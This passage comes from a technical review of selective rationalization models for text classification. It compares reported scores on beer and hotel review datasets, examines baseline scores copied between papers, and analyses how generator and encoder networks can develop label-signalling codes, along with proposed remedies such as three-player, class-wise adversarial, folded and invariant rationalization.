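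The hotel annotations come closer to marking reasons than the beer annotations, which only record each sentence's topic. In one hotel review, for example, the marked evidence on cleanliness is "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". The 2018 paper acknowledges that rationales are subjective and often vary between annotators, but it does not report how closely the five student annotators agreed.

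For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues counted ratings of 0.4 (2 stars) or lower as negative and 0.6 (3 stars) or higher as positive. This left very few negative reviews among those with sentence labels; for appearance, there are 13, compared with 923 positive ones. Overlap scores on beer therefore measure almost exclusively how well a model explains favourable ratings, whereas the hotel test has about as many negative reviews as positive ones.

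### What people could tell from the selected words

Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess both the aspect and the sentiment of a review from the selected words. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's highlighting. They took 100 reviews per aspect from the development sets, half positive and half negative. Black squares replaced every unselected word or punctuation mark, hiding about 90% of the text. Workers chose from six answers, such as "service - negative".

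The instructions asked workers to guess at random if necessary and warned them about tricks. A review might read "This is not bad", for instance, with the "not" hidden. The warning was needed because the test also included selections from other methods, some of which deliberately argued for the wrong label. For the 2016 design (RNP), the results were:

| Reviews | Sentiment correct | Aspect correct | Both correct |
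|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Hotel service | 87% | 81% | 71% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 88% | 42% | 40% |
| Beer appearance | 72% | 72% | 54% |
| Beer aroma | 72% | 70% | 57% |
| Beer palate | 61% | 80% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The cleanliness and palate selections failed in opposite ways. Workers who read the words selected for cleanliness could nearly always tell whether the guest was happy, but they did barely better than chance at identifying what the opinion was about. With only 100 reviews, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. The model had apparently selected general praise and complaints, or remarks about other parts of the stay. For palate, workers usually recognised the topic but often misjudged the opinion, as they would with a selection like "medium body, medium carbonation".

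Chang and colleagues' own method did better on all three hotel aspects, with 74%, 78% and 52% for both answers together. So workers could achieve more than 40% on cleanliness from selections of similar length. The experiment did not include the students' highlighted words or complete reviews, so it is unclear how much more they could have achieved.

The experiment also shows that a selection can be informative without closely matching the annotations. Workers did best on service, even though RNP's selections overlapped clearly less with the annotations for service than for location.

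### Overlap with the annotations

At least four papers have published RNP scores from recurrent networks on these reviews. Chang and colleagues used LSTMs. Liu and colleagues, *Breaking Free from MMI* and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but smaller. The following F1 scores leave out results that a paper copied from an earlier one:

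| Beer reviews | Selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10–12% | 56.2 | 57.3 | 47.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 13–19% | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| *Breaking Free from MMI* | 15% | 66.5 | 65.8 | – |
| *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* | 10% | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Same paper | 20% | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| Same paper | 30% | 65.7 | 52.0 | 41.5 |

| Hotel reviews | Selected | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
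|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 11% | 48.6 | 39.1 | 33.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 9–11% | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| *Breaking Free from MMI* | 15% | – | 46.8 | 35.6 |

The hotel scores are much lower than most of the beer scores, but the students also marked less text. They highlighted 8.5% of the words for location, 11.5% for service and 8.9% for cleanliness, compared with 12.4% to 18.5% in the beer annotations, so random selection would also score lower on hotels. Relative to chance, RNP did better on hotel location than on beer appearance in Liu and colleagues' results. Its precision was 46.2% for location, more than five times the chance level, and 72.0% for beer appearance, about four times. For service and cleanliness, it was about three times the chance level.

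With a precision of 29.1% on cleanliness, the model selected about 16 words in a typical review, of which four or five were among the 13 the students had marked. A shortage of training data can't explain the low precision, since the cleanliness set is ten times the size of the location set.

Some of the annotations would be hard for any model to match. One review has a positive label for cleanliness, but the only evidence is that the guests had a "comfortable" stay. Liu and colleagues' model instead selected phrases about the breakfast and the friendly staff, which suit a positive label but have little to do with cleanliness.

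The low overlap did not prevent accurate classification. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RNP classified 97.5% of hotel reviews correctly for location, 97.5% for service and 96.0% for cleanliness. That is five to eight mistakes on a test set of 200 reviews. When they rebuilt RNP with three recurrent layers instead of one, accuracy on cleanliness was 97.0%, but the F1 of its rationales fell to 9.4. Their precision was 9.0%, practically the same as for random selection.

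On beer aroma, by contrast, extra layers raised F1 from 58.1 with one layer to 63.7 with three and 71.0 with five. The learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, also mattered. Liu and colleagues got the best F1 for aroma when the encoder's rate was about a fifth of the generator's. They suggest that the encoder otherwise learns too quickly and adapts to poor selections before the generator has improved. RNP scores therefore depend partly on the implementation.

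Scores can vary a lot between runs of the same implementation. *Breaking Free from MMI* repeated each experiment with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. F1 had a standard deviation of 10.4 points for aroma, compared with 2.1 for appearance and about 1 for the two hotel aspects. All the single-layer aroma scores in the table except the 49.8 and 52.0 are within one standard deviation of that paper's average, so the differences between them may be due to chance. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* used one seed throughout, arguing that chance was unlikely to explain its improvements because it tested so many datasets and selection rates. That argument reasonably supports the overall pattern, since the paper's method raised RNP's F1 in all nine beer comparisons, but it doesn't show that any single score is reliable.

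### Which results are new and which are copies

Researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the baseline. This is legitimate if the data and settings are the same, but it can make one result look like several.

Three papers report an F1 of 33.5 for RNP because they share one result, Liu and colleagues' score for hotel service. Liu and colleagues' hotel scores differ from the 2019 scores and aren't marked as copied, so they appear to come from new runs. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports new RNP runs on beer but marks its hotel rows as taken from Liu and colleagues. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) has an RNP row with the same numbers as Liu and colleagues' service row: a selection rate of 11.0%, accuracy of 97.5%, precision of 34.2%, recall of 32.9% and F1 of 33.5.

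That score may also be unusually low. Chang and colleagues had obtained 39.1 for service at the same selection rate, and the new runs in *Breaking Free from MMI* gave 46.8. The new runs selected more text (about 15%), which makes high recall easier. But their precision was also higher, 41.0% against 34.2%, so the extra text can't fully explain the higher score.

A low baseline makes new methods look better. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* proposes A2I, which adds a network that looks for meaningless selections the encoder has learned to rely on. A2I's F1 for service was 47.1, which was 13.6 points above the copied RNP baseline. *Breaking Free from MMI* ran both methods itself, with about 15% of the text selected, and got 46.8 for RNP and 47.1 for A2I. That difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the variation between seeds. For cleanliness, the improvement shrank from 4.8 points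 to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues also copied some scores. Their RNP scores in a separate beer test with short rationales come from Chang and colleagues, so the test compares their new model with GRUs to an older baseline with LSTMs. Copying can also introduce discrepancies. *Breaking Free from MMI* and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* both attribute their scores for RNP with the pretrained network BERT to the same 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, but for appearance at a selection rate of about 10%, one gives an F1 of 25.2 and the other 20.0, and neither explains the difference.

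### Why the scores are lower than in 2016

The change from precision to F1 is the easiest part to check, because it is only arithmetic. Combining Lei and colleagues' precision with the estimated recall from the previous section gives a rough F1 for the dependent generator:

| Aspect | 2016 precision | 2016 F1 (estimated) | Precision in 2022 | F1 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 96.3% | 83 | 72.0% | 72.3 |
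| Smell | 95.1% | 59 | 59.0% | 58.1 |
| Palate | 80.2% | 58 | 63.1% | 65.5 |

The 2022 columns show Liu and colleagues' scores for RNP. The original model had low recall, so its F1 would have been about the same as theirs on smell and lower on palate. Comparing a 2016 precision of 95% with a later F1 of 58 therefore gives a false impression of decline. However, precision did fall on all three aspects, which needs another explanation.

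Higher selection rates explain some of the fall. Liu and colleagues' models selected about twice as much text for smell and palate as the 2016 models had. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* tested the effect of the rate directly. For aroma, RNP's precision was 81.3% when it selected 10% of the words and 43.6% when it selected about 21%. In a 100-word review, that is about 8 correct words out of 10 selected, compared with 9 out of 21, so almost all the additional words were outside the annotated sentences. Each setting was run with only one seed, so some of this drop could be due to chance.

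The selection rate can't explain the lower precision for appearance. Chang and colleagues' model selected less text than the original, 11.9% against 14%, but its precision was 24 points lower, at 72.0%.

The switch from ratings to classes is a plausible cause. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 become the same positive label, so the encoder can predict the label without the words that distinguish an excellent beer from a decent one. Chang and colleagues write that two-class labels make the task harder and that their RNP scores are therefore not directly comparable with the 2016 results. But neither they nor Liu and colleagues trained the same model on both ratings and classes, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

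The training data also shrank when the labels changed. Lei and colleagues' subsets had 80,000 to 90,000 reviews each. Dropping the middling ratings and balancing the classes left training sets of about 34,000 reviews for appearance, 30,000 for aroma and 27,000 for palate. The test sets changed less, with the one for appearance going from 994 reviews to 936. Less training data could well lead to worse selections, but these papers don't measure the effect.

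Later versions also stopped using REINFORCE to train the generator. Chang and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which makes predictions with a mask of exact zeros and ones but ignores the rounding step during backpropagation. Liu and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the generator's scores and replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation that backpropagation can pass through. Both methods avoid the noisy gradient estimates of REINFORCE, which might improve the selections, but their own gradients are only approximately right. No comparison in these papers isolates how the change in training method affected the selections.

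The researchers also chose the final model differently. Lei and colleagues kept the model from the epoch with the lowest total loss, including the penalties. Chang and colleagues stopped training RNP when its classification accuracy on the development set was highest, and the hotel results show that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the selected words. However, they also tried several settings and reported the one that scored best on the annotated reviews, which should have made RNP look better.

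Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation is the best evidence that the original precision was not a fluke. It still predicted ratings, and its precision was within two points of the 2016 results on every aspect. The later drop in precision was therefore probably caused by changes to the task, the data and the training. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by training the same network on the same reviews, first with their ratings and then with two-class labels.

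## Do the selected words explain the prediction?

The argument that the selected words explain the prediction is that the encoder receives only those words, so no others can enter its calculation. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) concludes that this design ensures the selected words were responsible for the classification. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, researchers generally accept a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input, and the 2016 design meets that standard.

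The selected words may not explain the prediction, because the generator reads the whole review before it selects any of them. A generator that can find the evidence for a label can probably also predict the label. It could then signal the label through its choice of words, and the encoder would only have to learn which label each choice stands for. The selected words would still be the encoder's whole input, but they would mislead a reader who took them as the reasons for the prediction.

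### A code that satisfies the loss

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this failure degeneration and gives a minimal example. Suppose there are two classes and the full text always determines the label. The generator selects only the first word of a text in class 0 and only the last word of a text in class 1. The encoder can then predict every label correctly by checking whether it received the first or last word, regardless of what the word means.

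With the 2016 penalty weights used earlier ($\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$) and the labels scored as 0 and 1, the costs are as follows:

| Selection | Prediction error | Sparsity penalty | Contiguity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or last word only | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| Twenty words of real evidence in two spans | 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0024 | 0.0084 |

Lei and colleagues require only that the selection be short, coherent and sufficient to predict the label. The code, a single word at the edge of the text, meets all three requirements. The sparsity penalty is supposed to make rationales readable, but it favours the code because the penalty for selecting the real evidence is about nine times as large, even if that evidence predicts the label perfectly.

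The encoder has to tell a first word from a last word. This is easy if the program replaces unselected words with zeros, because the zeros come after a first word and before a last word. If the program drops the unselected words, the encoder receives a one-word text and has to rely on the word itself. A full stop, for instance, suggests a last word because most reviews end in one. The generator could also use a simpler code that works in both cases, selecting nothing for one class and one word for the other.

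### Signs of a code in beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also looked for degeneration in the 2016 design itself. The experiment used the extracts about appearance, counted ratings above 0.5 as positive, and penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colour words, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the generator can nearly always find such a word. According to the paper, the generator used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one.

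The model was 76.4% accurate on the development set, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full extracts. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the code did not generalise to new reviews. This is suggestive, but colour could also be a weak clue to the rating. If reviewers tend to prefer the look of dark beers, "dark-brown" is poor evidence rather than a code. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

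*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives clearer evidence with its introspective generator, which predicts the label from the full text before selecting words. On the balanced version of the same extracts, accuracy was 87.0% from the selected words, almost the same as from the complete extracts. Yet a separate network was 85.8% accurate from the words left over, slightly more than from those left over after a random selection. The generator was therefore passing on the label while selecting hardly any of the evidence for it. In the swamp-water review, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

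The original generator does not start from a predicted label, and it left much less evidence unselected in these extracts, even if some of its choices worked as a code.

The original task also used numerical ratings, which the paper argues are less prone to such codes because they give the generator more feedback. When the paper's reimplementation selected 10% of the words, its precision was 90.1% with ratings and 86.1% with two classes. The difference fits the argument, although precision does not measure codes directly.

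The generator could also use a code to signal ratings. A single selected word in a 145-word review can be in any of 145 positions, more than enough to signal a rating in half-star steps. But such a code is probably less likely to emerge in training than one for two classes. Two arbitrary signals can emerge by accident, whereas a code for ratings needs many signals in the right order, and words like "gorgeous" and "drab" help prediction from the start. The low error and high precision of the 2016 beer model therefore give less reason to suspect a code than the later results with two classes.

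### How a code can start

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the early rounds of training, when the generator selects words almost at random. In one of their examples, the 2016 design selected only a dash ("-") from a review labeled negative for aroma, and still predicted the label correctly. They argue that the encoder had learned from early selections to associate the dash with negative reviews. The generator could then lower the loss by selecting more dashes from negative reviews, which strengthened the association.

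*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes the same process in terms of probability. Suppose every review contains a full stop and half the reviews are positive. A full stop then does not help predict the label. But if the generator happens to select a full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, it creates a correlation that did not exist in the data, and a review with a selected full stop is 60% likely to be positive.

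To test how readily an encoder learns from meaningless selections, the paper trained a generator only to select about 10% of the words, with no reward for accurate predictions. An encoder trained on these selections was about 95% accurate for aroma on the training reviews, but this accuracy did not carry over to the validation set. A network trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so they contained little evidence of sentiment. The encoder had probably memorised accidental patterns in the training reviews, since the generator was not trained to signal the labels. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the explanation, in which the encoder adapts to poor selections, but not the later development of a shared code.

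Yu and colleagues explain why the two networks can stay stuck afterwards, a problem they call interlocking. An encoder trained only on poor selections makes larger errors on better words because it has never learned to use them, so training doesn't push the generator to select those words. When the generator selects one sentence, they prove that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities if the encoder is fully trained for each choice of probabilities. A concave curve can have a low point at each end, so gradient descent may settle at the worse one.

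### A proof that one feature is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved a general version of the objection for methods that train a selector and a predictor together. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The input fully determines the class.
- There are at least as many input features as classes.
- The penalty rises with the number of selected features.

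Under these assumptions, the best solution never selects more than one feature from an input. The selector first determines the class, then selects a feature whose position stands for that class. The predictor can get the class from the position alone. Its predictions are already perfect, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty. A second result extends the argument to uncertain labels by letting different masks stand for different probabilities.

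These proofs describe the best solution for sufficiently flexible networks, which training may not reach, but the experiments show that it can come close. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a related method, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X selected a single pixel per image and predicted the digit with 96.0% accuracy. They then gave the same pixels to a separate network, which had been trained on images with random pixels hidden and so could not have learned L2X's code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the position of the pixel had carried nearly all the information L2X used to predict the digit.

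Another of their proofs covers a less obvious failure, in which every selected feature is real evidence. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A generator can read the troponin level and select the relevant scan without selecting the troponin level. The predictor can then infer which case applies from the kind of scan it receives, so troponin affects every prediction without ever appearing in the rationale.

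In three artificial datasets with such a deciding feature, the jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, selected it every time. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, independently of the selector, so the two cannot learn a shared code. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and the separate network was 86.7% accurate when given its selections. None of these experiments used text or the 2016 model, but the mathematical setting is close enough for the proofs to apply to that model's two-class versions, except that they don't cover its contiguity penalty. With two classes, that penalty does not rule out a code either, because selecting nothing for one class and a single word at one end of the text for the other still separates them with the smallest penalty.

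### What people take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, mainly on conceptual grounds, that people who see highlighted text assume someone chose it for a purpose. They may read it as a summary chosen before the decision, or as evidence for a decision already made. The 2016 design guarantees neither. If the generator has already determined the label, its selection is not a neutral summary, and nothing ensures that the selected words support the label for the reasons that determined it.

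Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" when it carries information in a form readers would not expect. Examples include the first-word code, the number of commas selected, and an empty selection that stands for one class by default.

A "dominant selector" is harder to spot, because the selected word means what it appears to mean. One invented example is a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If the generator has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, it could infer a negative label from that word, then select "disappointed", which reliably leads the encoder to the same label. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, although neither word would appear in the rationale.

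Another experiment tested whether masks contain information about the label. A separate network received only the zeros and ones of each mask, without any words, and tried to predict the original model's decision. For the 2016 design, it was right for 69.1% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset about clinical trials, it did about as well as guessing (33.5% against 33.3%). In another test on the film reviews, counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and selected words predicted 57.8% of the decisions, while the same kind of counts from the full text predicted 51.2%.

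The paper acknowledges that these results are compatible with the generator encoding the label in the shape of its selection, but do not establish it. Complaints may be longer than praise or come later in a review, in which case selecting the real evidence would reveal the label in the same way. Showing that the encoder uses the shape would require changing the mask while keeping the evidence the same.

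As an alternative, the paper has a predictor label the full text first. A selector then picks words, and the predictor has to reach the same label from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision and prevents the selector from influencing it. But it gives up the 2016 design's main guarantee, because the original decision may have depended on any word in the text.

### When the selection looks reasonable

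Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct a model whose rationales explain nothing:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and predicts whether it is positive or negative.
2. A selector picks the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. A second classifier learns to reproduce the prediction from the selected words.

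The model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but the rationale shows only what that classifier decided, not why. The problem would be harder to notice if the selector picked the three most positive words after a positive prediction and the three most negative after a negative one. These rationales would look convincing and might match human annotations. A single generator could learn to imitate the first two steps, and the model would then look just like an ordinary generator and encoder.

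This constructed counterexample proves that the architecture alone cannot guarantee an explanation, but it does not show how often training produces such a model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people need to understand how the generator selects words before treating the selection as an explanation.

Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable the selections are in two models, one using the 2016 method and the other using Bastings and colleagues' partly continuous masks. They took sentences from film reviews, each with one of five sentiment labels, and replaced single words with close alternatives, such as "narrative" for "story". They kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in about 23% of these cases with the 2016 method and 34% with the partly continuous masks. In a separate check of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 left the sentiment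 unchanged and that the same rationale would still be adequate for all 91.

With the 2016 method, 78% of the changes in selection were at the replaced word itself, compared with only 30% for the other model. A change there is less worrying than one elsewhere in the sentence. After seeing ten examples of a model's selections, graduate students tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would get by guessing. These experiments show that the generator is hard to predict, but its selections can be unstable without being a code.

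### A third network for the unselected words

Degeneration leaves most of the evidence outside the rationale, so *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If $L_r$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction from the rationale and $L_u$ that of the prediction from the unselected words, the generator incurs an extra penalty proportional to

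$$\max(L_r - L_u + h,\ 0).$$

The penalty disappears only when the prediction from the unselected words is worse than the prediction from the rationale by at least the margin $h$. Suppose $h$ is 0.3, the loss from the rationale is 0.2 and the loss from the unselected words is 0.4. The penalty is then 0.1. Moving more evidence into the rationale could raise the loss from the unselected words to 0.5 and bring the penalty to zero. Training adjusts the new network's parameters to make its predictions as accurate as possible and the generator's parameters to make that difficult, which is why the method is called a "three-player game".

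With the first-word code, both losses would be close to zero because nearly all the evidence remains outside the rationale. The penalty would be about $h$, so the code would no longer be cheap. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports the following effects, where "remaining" refers to a prediction from the unselected words:

| Task and generator | Selected, without third network | Remaining, without | Selected, with third network | Remaining, with |
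|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Beer appearance, introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Relations between nouns, 2016 design | 73.5% | 36.8% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Relations between nouns, introspective | 75.2% | 56.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |
| AskUbuntu, 2016 design | 43.6 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 46.1 |

The beer and relation results are accuracies, while AskUbuntu uses mean average precision. The third network helped most where degeneration was worst. Adding it to the introspective generator lowered accuracy from the remaining beer words by 12 points and accuracy from the selected words by less than two. For the 2016 design, the change on the beer extracts was small, and the remaining words still predicted the label far better than chance. On full beer reviews with 20% of the words selected, recall against the annotated sentences rose from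 80.0% to 85.2%.

Yu and colleagues later found that the three-player model gave almost no benefit on beer reviews. Its F1 was 68.2 for appearance, 66.7 for aroma and 50.3 for palate, compared with 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for their version of the 2016 design. Because their models selected whole sentences, they could not use single words as codes, and there may have been little degeneration to remove.

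The 2019 paper proved that any selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact minimises the three-player loss. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a generator could select all the evidence plus a cue, such as the first word or the first two words. This selection would also be sufficient and comprehensive, and it could be compact enough to minimise the loss, but the encoder could rely on the cue and ignore the evidence. The third network can therefore rule out rationales that omit evidence, but it cannot ensure that the encoder uses the evidence.

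### Two generators that compete over each class

Class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes uninformative words useless as signals. It trains two generators and a discriminator for each class. For the positive class, for example, one generator selects words from positive reviews, and the other selects words from negative reviews that could pass as evidence for a positive label. The discriminator receives only the selected words and estimates which generator they came from. The first generator is trained to make its selections recognisable, and the second is trained to imitate them.

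Suppose "gorgeous" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, while nearly all reviews contain a full stop. If the first generator selects full stops, the second can do the same, and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. If the first selects "gorgeous" wherever it occurs, the second can match it in only 2% of negative reviews. Chang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the best imitation follows this rule for each word $i$:

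$$q_i = \min(p_i, Q_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the first generator selects the word, $Q_i$ is how often the word occurs in the other class, and $q_i$ is how often the second generator should select it. The first generator does best by choosing words that are more common in its own class. The proof treats a review as an unordered set of words that occur independently within each class, so it does not cover phrases such as "not gorgeous".

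CAR matched the annotations better than the 2016 design in most tests. On beer reviews, its F1 was higher for appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5) but lower for aroma (40.1 against 57.3). On Amazon reviews with separate lists of pros and cons, its F1 was higher for both books (43.6 against 29.5) and electronics (46.4 against 31.3). These scores measure agreement with human annotations, so they are only indirect evidence that CAR avoids codes.

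CAR also differs from the 2016 design because its generators search for evidence for whichever class a user names, even if that class is wrong. For one positive review of a beer's appearance, CAR selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" for the positive label and "really light body like water" for the negative one, although the second phrase is not about appearance. Such opposing selections can help a person weigh a review, but they do not show what determined a particular prediction.

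### Shared layers

Liu and colleagues proposed folded rationalization (FR) in 2022. In FR, the generator and the encoder share recurrent layers and differ only in their final layer. The shared layers first process the full review, and the generator's final layer turns the result into a mask. The shared layers then process only the selected words, and the encoder's final layer predicts the label. Because the shared layers also learn from full reviews, they should be less likely to adapt to a few meaningless selections.

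Liu and colleagues tested this by deliberately creating a code for the palate aspect. Before joint training, they taught the generator to select the first word for one class and leave it out for the other. The percentages in the first column are approximate targets for how accurately this signalled the label:

| Accuracy of the planted code | 2016 design: prediction accuracy | 2016 design: F1 | FR: prediction accuracy | FR: F1 |
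|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

When the planted code was strongest, the 2016 design made its most accurate predictions, but its rationales had almost no overlap with the annotations. The strongest code also hurt FR, but FR still found much of the annotated text. The test gave training a bad start on purpose, so it doesn't measure how often training starts that way on its own.

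Without a planted code, FR had a higher F1 than the 2016 design on all six beer and hotel aspects. The gain was 15.3 points for aroma and 1.5 for palate. FR's predictions were less accurate for hotel location (93.5% against 97.5%) and service (94.5% against 97.5%).

Liu and colleagues also give a proof that FR's prediction is the same for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words. If so, a dash and a full stop could not signal different labels. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a model that fits the data perfectly. They also infer from the generator's final layer giving the same result that the shared layers represent a word identically. This does not follow, because a linear layer with one output can give the same result for many different inputs.

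Even a complete proof would apply only to rationales without any informative words. It would not cover Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which picks strongly positive or negative words, or the film review, where the word "disappointed" is informative. In experiments, FR makes arbitrary codes less likely, but a generator with shared layers can still choose the label for one reason and select words that suggest a different one.

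### Faithful to the encoder, not to the whole model

In the original design, the rationale is faithful in the narrow sense that it contains all the text the encoder receives to compute the prediction. This is true regardless of how well the model was trained, as long as every unselected word is fully removed. The rationale is therefore useful to someone who needs to know which words the encoder could have used.

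The design does not guarantee that the encoder used the selected words for their meaning, or that those words were why the model as a whole reached its prediction. If a user complains that the model gave a beer a low appearance rating because of its smell, the absence of "stale" from the rationale does not prove the user wrong, because the generator also read that word and could have based its selection on it. Testing this would require changing "stale" in the original review and running both networks again.

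## When does the model select words that only correlate with the label?

A generator can also select words that help predict the label but describe something other than what the label rates. If beers that smell good usually feel good in the mouth too, "smells wonderful" is evidence for a high palate rating, even though the smell is not why the reviewer gave that rating. A person who read only those words would make the same guess and would usually be right, so the words are not a code between the two networks.

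*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "feature correlation" because it comes from the data, and calls the codes of the previous section "mask correlation" because they come from the selection.

### When the wrong phrase has the lower cost

Suppose 200 reviews each contain one phrase about smell and one about palate. A good palate rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The counts are invented:

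| Phrase | Good palate rating | Bad palate rating | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smells wonderful" | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| "smells stale" | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| "creamy body" | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| "watery body" | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| "medium body" | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

The palate phrases are perfect evidence in half of the reviews and useless in the other half, where the reviewer wrote only "medium body". With the 2016 penalty weights used earlier, the average costs are:

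| Selection | Squared error | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the palate phrase | 0.1250 | 0.0018 | 0.1268 |
| Always the smell phrase | 0.0900 | 0.0018 | 0.0918 |
| Both phrases | 0.0450 | 0.0036 | 0.0486 |
| Palate phrase, but smell phrase if the body is "medium" | 0.0450 | 0.0018 | 0.0468 |

The last two rows assume that the smell phrase is just as reliable in the reviews with "medium body". Always selecting the smell phrase gives a lower objective value than always selecting the palate phrase, and the option with the lowest value selects smell phrases in half of the reviews. The smell phrase also gives a lower cross-entropy, leaving 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label compared with 0.5 bits for the palate phrase.

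*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang et al.) constructs an example in which the label is a beer's smell rating, and the remarks on smell, on palate and on the beer overall each predict it with 90% accuracy. The maximum mutual information criterion then gives no reason to select the remark on smell over the other two.

A generator can select words that only correlate with the label even when the right words are better evidence. In an example by Liu and colleagues, half of the beers come from a reputable brand. A reputable beer has a 90% chance of smelling good and, separately, a 90% chance of tasting good. For other beers, both chances are 10%. The smell rating agrees with the remark on smell 90% of the time. If a review says the beer tastes good, the probability that it smells good is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability of a good smell rating is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.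 Taste remarks therefore predict the smell rating less well than smell remarks do (0.9), but far better than chance (0.5), so a generator that finds the taste remarks first may keep selecting them.

### Changing the data instead of the objective

Lei and colleagues wrote that the model "can be confused" by the strong correlation between aspects, so they trained it on de-correlated subsets of the data. This weakened the correlation but did not change the training objective.

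This solution requires ratings of the other aspects and many reviews in which those ratings diverge. It failed for taste even with more than 1.5 million beer reviews. A hospital with a few thousand reports, each labelled for a single finding, could not use it. The method also can't remove a correlation with something nobody rated, such as the name of the brewery.

The 2016 precision figures therefore come from a model trained on unusually favourable data. They don't show what the same model would select after training on unfiltered reviews.

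### Rationales that work in every environment

Chang and colleagues changed the objective. They assume that the training data come from several environments, or groups of texts that differ in how common certain features are. For beer reviews, each brand could be an environment, because some brands do better on appearance and others on palate. A remark on smell should predict the smell rating equally well for every brand, but how well a remark on palate predicts it depends on how often good palate and good smell go together within the brand.

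Their method, INVRAT, keeps the maximum mutual information criterion and adds a constraint:

$$\max_Z I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y \perp E \mid Z.$$

The constraint means that once the rationale $Z$ is known, the environment $E$ gives no further information about the label $Y$. In the example with three equally good remarks, Chang and colleagues add a second environment where 60% of beers smell good instead of 50%. The probability of a good rating given a good remark on smell stays at 0.9, but it rises from 0.9 to 0.926 given a good overall remark and to 0.912 given a good palate remark. These changes are small, but they violate the constraint.

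INVRAT enforces it with three networks:

1. A generator selects the words.
2. One predictor receives only those words.
3. A second predictor receives the same words and the environment they came from.

The generator's loss is the first predictor's loss plus a penalty that grows with the second predictor's advantage over the first. If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the selected words must relate to the label differently in different environments, and the penalty pushes the generator to select other words.

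To create environments, Chang and colleagues used the same regression as Lei and colleagues' 2016 paper, except that they left out the overall rating. They trained the model on reviews with small prediction errors, the kind that Lei and colleagues had discarded. The quarter of the reviews with the smallest errors became the first environment, and the next quarter became the second. Each environment supplied 5,000 reviews, half of them positive.

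Every method had to select one unbroken passage of fixed length, because the baselines did much worse with adjustable penalties. With 20 words, the results were:

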